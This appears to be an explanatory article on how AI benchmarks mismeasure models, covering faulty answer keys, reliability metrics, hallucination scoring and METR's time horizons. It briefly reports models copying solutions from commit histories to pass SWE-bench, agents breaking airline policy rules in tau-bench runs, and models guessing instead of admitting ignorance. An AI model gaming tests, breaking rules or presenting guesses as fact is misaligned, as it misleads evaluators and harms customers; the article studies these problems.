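Most of these ceilings are below 80.3%, but probably few of the tasks are strictly impossible. An over-strict test rejects many correct solutions but accepts the one that uses the expected name, which a model can guess or infer from the project's conventions. If agents passed 31% of the unfair tasks, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, the engineers' count would allow a score of about 83%.

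Leaks could also account for the gap. Dan and colleagues cite another repaired version of the test, with leaks blocked, in which 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The auditors may also have marked some fair tasks as broken. The 80.3% alone doesn't prove cheating, and the published figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

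In October, Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI released a repaired version of the benchmark. They changed 391 tasks and removed 89, which together made up 66% of the original set. That share is much higher than OpenAI's, partly because it includes 223 tasks whose only individual change was to grading files and 15 whose edits fixed no defect. Scale AI has an interest in keeping its benchmark in use, but its engineers checked each repaired instruction by having a colleague solve the task using only the new text.

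One of the repaired tasks shows how a bad test hides ability. The agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test expected "Sample", but the instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". No earlier set-up had passed. After the engineers added an instruction to omit the extension, all five systems they tested solved the task.

Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. These results can't rule out memorisation, because the original solutions were public before the models existed.

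### Wrong answers in the key

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. Epoch AI, which built the set, once estimated that about 1 problem in 20 had errors, based on second reviews of a random sample. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives a higher final count, listing 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, 19 had errors. If all 19 had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 62% on that tier. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by a consultancy, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected tier. It also reports that all scores rose while rankings stayed broadly the same. Correcting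 wrong answer keys would be expected to have this effect, because they penalise every model that finds the right answer.

Epoch was correcting its own work and had little to gain from a high error count. OpenAI's role is more awkward. It commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50 held-out questions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

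The airline part of tau-bench has an even larger share of faulty tasks. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses the airline's tools to change a booking or process a refund. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 tasks as faulty and refers readers to *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Amazon researchers of the actions that cause agents to fail on such tests. Princeton doesn't sell the agents it ranks, so it has less at stake in the result than the developers do.

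Some of τ-bench's airline tasks have answer keys with the wrong passenger details, and some involve dates that have already passed. Other answer keys require actions that the airline's policy forbids, such as cancelling certain flights, as Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* explains. An agent fails such a task if it follows the policy and can pass by breaking it.

The best accuracy on all 50 of τ-bench's airline tasks is 58.8%. An agent that passed only the 26 sound tasks would score at most 52%, so agents must sometimes pass faulty ones. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports accuracy of up to 83.1% on the sound tasks alone. The original test therefore understates how well the best agents handle a customer's request.

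### When an accurate score measures the wrong thing

A test with no errors can still be a poor measure of "reasoning" or "expertise". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well benchmark designers support their claims to measure such abilities. The reviewers narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then coded each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

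Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Weak validity can make a model look worse or better than it is. A model that reasons well may fail a reasoning test because the test demands an unusual answer format, and 21.1% of the benchmarks required a specific format. A high score on questions from the AIME competition doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers, because the competition bans calculators and its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

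The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and most of its papers predate the current agent tests. Its reviewers also disagreed fairly often. On 46 papers that two people coded, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

A further problem is that companies choose which test results to announce. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, which makes it hard to compare models from different companies. The most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of releases. Developers also described the same test differently. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that cited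 it presented it that way. Others cited it as evidence of "reasoning" or "cost-efficient intelligence".

Baack and colleagues then read the papers behind five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. All five papers distinguish knowledge from reasoning without defining the difference, and the researchers found little discussion of whether models were reasoning or recalling answers. The questions in GPQA Diamond, which developers often present as a general test of reasoning, are 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. Its designers intended it for research on supervising AI when people can't easily check the answers. Five papers are too few to support a claim about all 231 benchmarks, but at least one of the five tests appeared in 74.5% of releases.

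Published criticism seems to have had little effect on which tests developers cite in release announcements. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed literature contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the test's mentions in release announcements that year came after FutureHouse's report.

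### What the remedies cost

Private test sets guard against contamination, but outsiders can't check the questions. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, so readers had little way to test the estimate of 1 error in 20 problems until Epoch replaced it. Public tests aren't always corrected quickly either. SWE-bench Verified had been available for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit. Some outsiders may still have access to a private test, as OpenAI did to FrontierMath.

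Correcting an existing test keeps the useful part of it, but the work is slow. For SWE-Bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. Scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable, so older models have to be rerun. Correcting a test also doesn't remove answers that a model has memorised. Tau-bench's maintainers issued corrected tasks in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, but older published scores are still based on the faulty ones.

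Repairing a test can also reveal that it has become too easy. Dan and colleagues accept that small score differences between the strongest systems on their repaired set don't reflect differences in capability. They added a hard subset of 51 tasks. Scores on it range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but it can't separate the top four systems.

Newly written questions are safer from leaks because no model has been trained on them. OpenAI favours private tasks written by domain experts, with answers graded by trained reviewers, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Baack and colleagues note that regularly renewed tests are harder to create and that older models must be rerun to keep scores comparable. New questions also need auditing. Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems from scratch and other experts reviewed them, yet 42% contained errors.

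## The same task run many times

A test with sound questions and no leaks can still hide how a model behaves when it gets the same task twice. An average score doesn't separate steady results from erratic ones, but two other statistics do: pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

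pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

pass^k = *p*^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

Two agents can both average 80% if one has an 80% chance of solving each task and the other always solves the same 80% of tasks. Over five attempts, the first agent has about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of solving a task every time (pass^5) and a more than 99.9% chance of solving it at least once (pass@5). The second agent scores 80% on both measures.

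The erratic agent is the better choice if answers are easy to check. When a program can verify each answer, as with a formal proof, a user can run the agent five times and keep an attempt that worked. When nobody checks, pass^k is closer to what the user experiences, and it is a demanding measure. An agent needs a 93.3% success rate on each attempt to have an even chance of getting ten out of ten right, and 99.3% to have the same chance of getting a hundred out of a hundred.

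### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposed twelve metrics to supplement the success rate. The researchers, all at Princeton University, studied how engineers and regulators judge aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. They grouped their metrics into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

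Consistency concerns repeated runs under the same conditions. If p̂ is the share of runs in which an agent solved a given task, its outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if exactly half succeed. Over very many runs, the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The steady agent scores 1, because a task that it fails every time counts as fully consistent. With only five runs per task, the erratic agent would average about 0.49, because all five runs sometimes succeed by luck.

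Three other consistency metrics measure how similarly the agent worked from run to run. One compares the mix of actions, and another compares their order. The third, resource consistency, covers cost, time and the number of calls to outside tools. It equals e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of the standard deviation to the mean.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 60% to 48% scores 0.8. The researchers calculate this ratio separately for failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.

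The predictability metrics use the agent's rating of its own confidence, from 0 to 100, after it finishes a task. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, for example if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, with results grouped by confidence. Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, so random ratings score about 0.5.

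An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. If the erratic agent always says it is 80% confident, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user still can't tell which results to check. The Brier score takes account of both. In this study it is

1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

where *c* is the stated confidence as a fraction, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The safety score here covers only rule-breaking. It is 1 minus the product of the chance that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its customer-service runs, with an average severity of 0.60, so it scored 1 − 0.064 × 0.60, or 0.962.

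The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging it in could hide one disaster among 99 harmless runs.

### How the Princeton team ran the tests

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, which has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. The second was the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors.

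According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero. Results still varied, because rounding and server load can change a model's output slightly, and one different word early on can change the steps an agent takes afterward.

To test robustness, the team had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. Software also simulated faults, such as timeouts, in 20% of tool calls. In a separate test, the software changed details like the date format. GPT-4o checked the transcripts for broken rules.

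OpenAI and Google gave the researchers computing credits, though the main finding is not flattering to either company. Over 24 months of new models, overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

### Consistent failure also counts

Princeton HAL publishes the detailed results on a dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Its τ-bench pages for *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* show how unevenly the metrics changed.

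| Result on 26 τ-bench tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
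| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy nearly quadrupled from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency rose by less than a tenth. But much of the older model's consistency comes from failing the same tasks every time.

The dashboard's figures allow a rough estimate of how many tasks each model passed on some runs and failed on others. The figures fit three runs per task, although the paper describes five. An accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. The consistency scores also match three runs exactly. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 5 of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 6 and Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, on 7. The gain in outcome consistency from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 is therefore a difference of two tasks, far too few to establish a trend.

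The same arithmetic gives pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs. GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 tasks in all three runs, a pass^3 of about 70%, and 23 or 24 tasks at least once, a pass@3 of about 90%. Claude 3 Haiku solved at most 3 tasks in all three runs. A customer who needs the job done on every attempt would see a very large improvement from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy holds for consistency as Rabanser and colleagues define it, but not for pass^k.

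Princeton HAL's *Benchmark: GAIA* shows the same pattern. The least accurate of the 15 models got 12.9% of answers right but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, tied for the highest. The other models' consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. One model with 62.8% accuracy scored only 0.60 for consistency, so its users would often get a different result by asking again.

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. Smaller models could also be more consistent partly because they fail the same tasks on every run.

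Agents also tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. On GAIA, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for the consistency of its mix of actions and 0.61 for the consistency of their order. This matters much more to a company that has to audit how an agent reached a decision than to someone who only wants the answer. The same model's resource consistency of 0.69 means costs and similar quantities typically varied by about 37% of their average. This variation makes the price or duration of a single task hard to predict, though a business with thousands of requests can absorb it.

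### Better calibrated, but still poor at spotting failures

Calibration improved far more than consistency did. On τ-bench, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 67 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 11 for GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues found the clearest progress in Anthropic's models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

A model can become better calibrated without learning anything about its own mistakes, though. An agent that always reported 95% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.28 at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 0.81 at GPT-5.5's, only because its success rate would be closer to 95%. The two models actually scored 0.38 and 0.84, so higher accuracy could account for most of the improvement. The Brier score clearly depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it.

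About five-sixths of the 0.19 rise in overall reliability on τ-bench between the two models came from the Brier score.

GPT-5.5's confidence ratings were only slightly better than giving the same estimate for every task. They had a Brier score of 0.844, where higher is better. If the model had always stated its average success rate, 79.5%, it would have scored 0.837.

Better discrimination between successful and failed runs would help a company decide which cases to pass to its staff. GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 means that when a successful run was paired with a failed one, the successful run had higher confidence 72% of the time. That is better than chance, but the score is based on only 16 failures. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents could raise their accuracy on τ-bench by skipping tasks with low confidence. Most did no better than if they had skipped tasks at random, and only Claude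 Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had modest success.

On GAIA, some newer models did worse than older ones when run many times on the same task. Princeton HAL's *Provider: Google* lists the Google models by name, so we can combine it with the GAIA results to compare two models from the same line, released 13 months apart.

| Result on GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
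| Accuracy | 46.7% | 79.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Calibration | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Overall reliability | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The newer model fails less than half as often as the older one, but its confidence predicts much less reliably which answers are wrong. This may be because newer models have learned to avoid the failures that were easy to notice, such as a page that wouldn't load. Someone who checks only the low-confidence answers could miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

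### Rewording an instruction and breaking a tool

On GAIA, agents built on the 15 models kept an average of 82% of their normal accuracy when the instructions were reworded and 97% when tools failed. With reworded instructions, the figure ranged from 66% to 100% across models. When tools failed, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95%.

Rabanser and colleagues call this result counterintuitive, since a typo seems a smaller obstacle than a broken tool. They found that rewording hurt agents less on τ-bench, where an agent has only a few valid actions, than on GAIA. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search and base its later steps on the wrong page.

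The comparison is less fair than it looks because the simulated faults were mild. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only 10.5% of faults remain after all three retries. When 20% of calls have faults, the agent receives a lasting error in about 2 calls out of 100.

The scores near 1 therefore don't show that agents can cope with a tool that stays broken. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Rabanser and colleagues say that the faults and format changes in their tests cover only a small part of what happens in practice.

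The rewordings did not always preserve the original task. GPT-4o was instructed to keep all the information, but one published example turns a question about the capital of "the country where the Eiffel Tower is located" into a question about Paris, which solves the first step for the agent. Other rewordings may have made a task harder by blurring a detail, and some of the lost accuracy would then be due to the rewording.

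### Fewer broken rules

Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one of the airline's rules in 64% of its runs on τ-bench, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. Other rules required the agent to verify a customer's identity and resist pressure to make exceptions.

GPT-5.5's 6% violation rate amounts to about five runs, so its average severity of 0.60 is very uncertain. The scale counts a medium violation as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged the violations, and Rabanser and colleagues leave human validation to future work. A drop from 64% to 6% is too large to be explained by a few misjudged transcripts, but GPT-4o may have missed subtler violations by stronger models.

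### Does enough capability make an agent reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, because equally accurate agents can differ in how consistent they are. They agree that a model that always succeeds is also consistent, but say current models are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks.

Under the consistency formula, an agent with average accuracy *a* can't have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)² over many runs. At 99% accuracy, this minimum is 0.96, so the sceptic is right that accuracy largely determines consistency. At 80%, it is only 0.36, so accuracy reveals very little about consistency. The most accurate model on GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 79.2% there and 80.8% on τ-bench. The study's newest model dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy on these two tests could be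 much closer to the level that ensures high consistency. Their accuracy would be lower on harder tests.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several routes may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid agent. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can change the weights or leave a metric out. That is reasonable advice for a buyer, but it weakens the overall score as a measure of progress across the industry, because different weights would give a different trend.

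The researchers also acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a narrow sample of agents' work and that they ran each with only one harness. They plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which many programmers use. A harness that checks its own results or repeats failed steps could make the same model much more consistent.

The choice of temperature may also have distorted the trend. The study ran several older models at zero temperature, which removes one source of variation. Users can't change the temperature of the reasoning models, so those ran at their defaults. All six models that the paper classes as reasoning models came out in December 2024 or later, so some newer models lacked an advantage in consistency that several older ones had. Even so, the reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others.

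How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful to a programmer who reviews every change, but it would be unacceptable for handling refunds without supervision. Time horizons are usually measured at success rates of 50% or 80%, both lower than this agent's.

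### Should a model guess?

A model that recognises its own uncertainty can decline to answer, but most tests don't reward it for doing so. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average, so abstaining never scores higher on average. OpenAI has argued that this is why hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, persist. Princeton HAL discusses the claim in *Insights*.

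The arithmetic is sound, and developers do compete on such tests, but this doesn't show that the tests are the main cause. A developer can accept a lower score and train its model to admit ignorance. The argument is also convenient for OpenAI, because it places much of the blame on evaluators.

A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing score worse than not answering. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *m* points, and no answer scores 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *m*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *m*/(1 + *m*). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 9 points raises that threshold to 90%.

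Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer in AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge by having models answer from memory. Its Omniscience Index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstaining counts as 0, so a model that declines every question scores higher than one that gets 40% right and 60% wrong, whose index is −20.

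The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including abstentions. A model with 55% correct answers and a hallucination rate of 86% would therefore be wrong on about 39% of all questions, not 86%.

Two Google models show why the index and plain accuracy can disagree. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview 56% for accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 55%, but their index scores were 16 and 33. The newer model scored higher on the index because it more often declined to answer instead of answering wrongly. If partly correct answers are ignored, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 40% of the questions and declined 4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on about 22% and declined 23%.

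Other leading models still guessed often in the spring. The newsletter writer karozieminski, in *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* (2026), quotes AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had the highest rate, after it had blamed tests for rewarding guesses.

The newsletter concludes that GPT-5.5 is the worst of the leading models for work with citations. The figures are a good reason not to ask it for references from memory. They are weaker evidence about a model that can search the web and open its sources, because its errors can also come from misreading a page or choosing a bad one.

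A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful either, since a model can reach 0% by never answering. The rate can even rise as a model improves. If the model learns the answers to questions it used to decline but keeps making the same mistakes elsewhere, wrong answers become a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right. Buyers should also look at accuracy and at how much harm a wrong answer would do in their own work. AA-Omniscience deducts only 1 point for a wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering even when it is only 51% sure, which is far too uncertain for a drug dose or a legal deadline.

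## How long a task models can complete

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were, and most benchmarks have no natural unit of difficulty. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed using human working time as the unit. A model's time horizon is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes tasks of that length at a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The model may finish much sooner, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it works alone for two hours.

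METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) focuses on task length because agents often seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step.

### From timed people to a curve

METR starts with tasks that a program can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), gives examples. The easiest tasks, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, take people a few seconds. A harder one, writing code for graphics processors to speed up a tool that tests trades on past data, takes a programmer about eight hours.

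Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

METR pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours.

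Two biases affect these times in opposite directions. The contractors have never seen the project before, so they take longer than someone who works on it every day. But METR leaves out failed attempts, which makes the times shorter because some of the people who gave up would have needed the most time.

Next, METR runs the model six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. It then fits a logistic curve to the results:

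chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same kind of curve, with an estimated difficulty in place of METR's logarithm of human time.

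GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon can't be used to predict which tasks fall into which group.

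### What a higher success rate costs

On the original tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the slope of the curve. A 50% chance of success means odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so

*β* = ln 4 / log₂(289/27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405

Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success fall by about a third (they are multiplied by e^(−0.405), or about 0.67).

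A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1. The natural logarithm of 99 is 4.595, and 4.595/0.405 is about 11.3, so 289 minutes has to be halved about 11.3 times, which gives a task length of about seven seconds.

| Required success rate | Length of task on Opus 4.5's curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

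The 99% figure is an extrapolation far beyond what the data support. It shows only how fast the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises, and is not a measurement of Opus 4.5. The curve probably underestimates the model's success rate on short tasks. It implies that Opus 4.5 would fail 8% of four-minute tasks, but METR found in 2025 that much older models almost never failed the shortest tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

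In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus argued that a graph based on a 50% success rate doesn't address reliability at all. He is right that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to dependable work, since Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% is less than a tenth as long. But models have been improving at the 80% level too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is close to Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. METR added the two models to its chart less than five months apart, but it changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.

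### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose only from 289 to 320 minutes, but the confidence interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729.

The estimated horizons of other models changed more. GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributed this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, so part of the apparent speed of progress depends on which tasks METR includes.

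The larger suite soon stopped giving precise estimates. By April, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR, referring to a slightly higher estimate of 14.5 hours, told Lee that a difference of one task could have moved it to 8 or 20 hours. His colleague David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

The estimates are noisy because models fail too few long tasks. METR needs tasks long enough that a model usually fails them to find the task length at which its success rate drops below 50%. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the data still give a lower limit for this time horizon but hardly any upper limit. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

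Longer tasks would solve this, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. Even in the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the other 26.

### The update of November 2026

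METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks.

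The length of task that models can complete kept growing exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. According to a report by The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025, it would grow about 3.3 times.

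The earlier results allow a check on the work-week figure. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, and OpenAI began rolling out Astra about nine months later. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would have grown about sixfold in that time, from 320 minutes to 32 hours. Applying the same growth to Opus 4.5's confidence interval gives a range of 17 to 73 hours. A 40-hour week falls within that range, so Astra's result doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. The check is only rough because METR had changed its tasks again and probably estimated the trend partly from the same models.

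The press rounded the figure to "about a work week," so it isn't exact. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from less than half that to more than five times that. The longer tasks should help set an upper limit, but only if the estimates of how long they take people are about right. If people actually needed half the estimated time, the horizon would also halve, a difference equal to 3.6 months of progress.

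METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who has just received a well-specified assignment, so someone who knows the project could do the same work faster. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. If success fell with task length at the same rate as it does for Opus 4.5, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 82% of three-hour tasks. By comparison, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

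### Tasks that need judgement

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check answers quickly and with little computation. Good choices are much harder to reward when nobody can define success precisely or when the result takes months, as in choosing a new research direction.

METR included tasks that require judgement without fast feedback. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier.

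Press accounts of this result are harsher than METR's own. Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgement, which is hard to reconcile with METR's wording. Newsroom America says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That could be true even if the best models are borderline above the bar, because a design can be competent without being worth a researcher's time to build. METR's wording supports only the conclusion that the newest models are close to an acceptable standard but not comfortably past it.

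METR's staff are well placed to judge these designs because designing evaluations is their job. Their scores will also reflect their own tastes and research priorities, so another institute might prefer different proposals.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is a fair test of a skill researchers need, because they often have to judge whether an argument is good before they can run an experiment. But such arguments have no answer key, so the result depends on whose scores METR treats as correct.

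The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in one year is substantial, but it can't be converted into a doubling time because the steps between grades have no fixed size. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

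### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon ignores how much a model costs to run and counts each task as a pass or a fail. METR has proposed a second measure, the expenditure horizon, that addresses both problems. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR compares how much improvement a given budget buys from an AI agent and from human labour, including the cost of computing for experiments. Agents tend to make cheap gains early and then fall behind, so the expenditure horizon is the budget above which people become better value than the agent.

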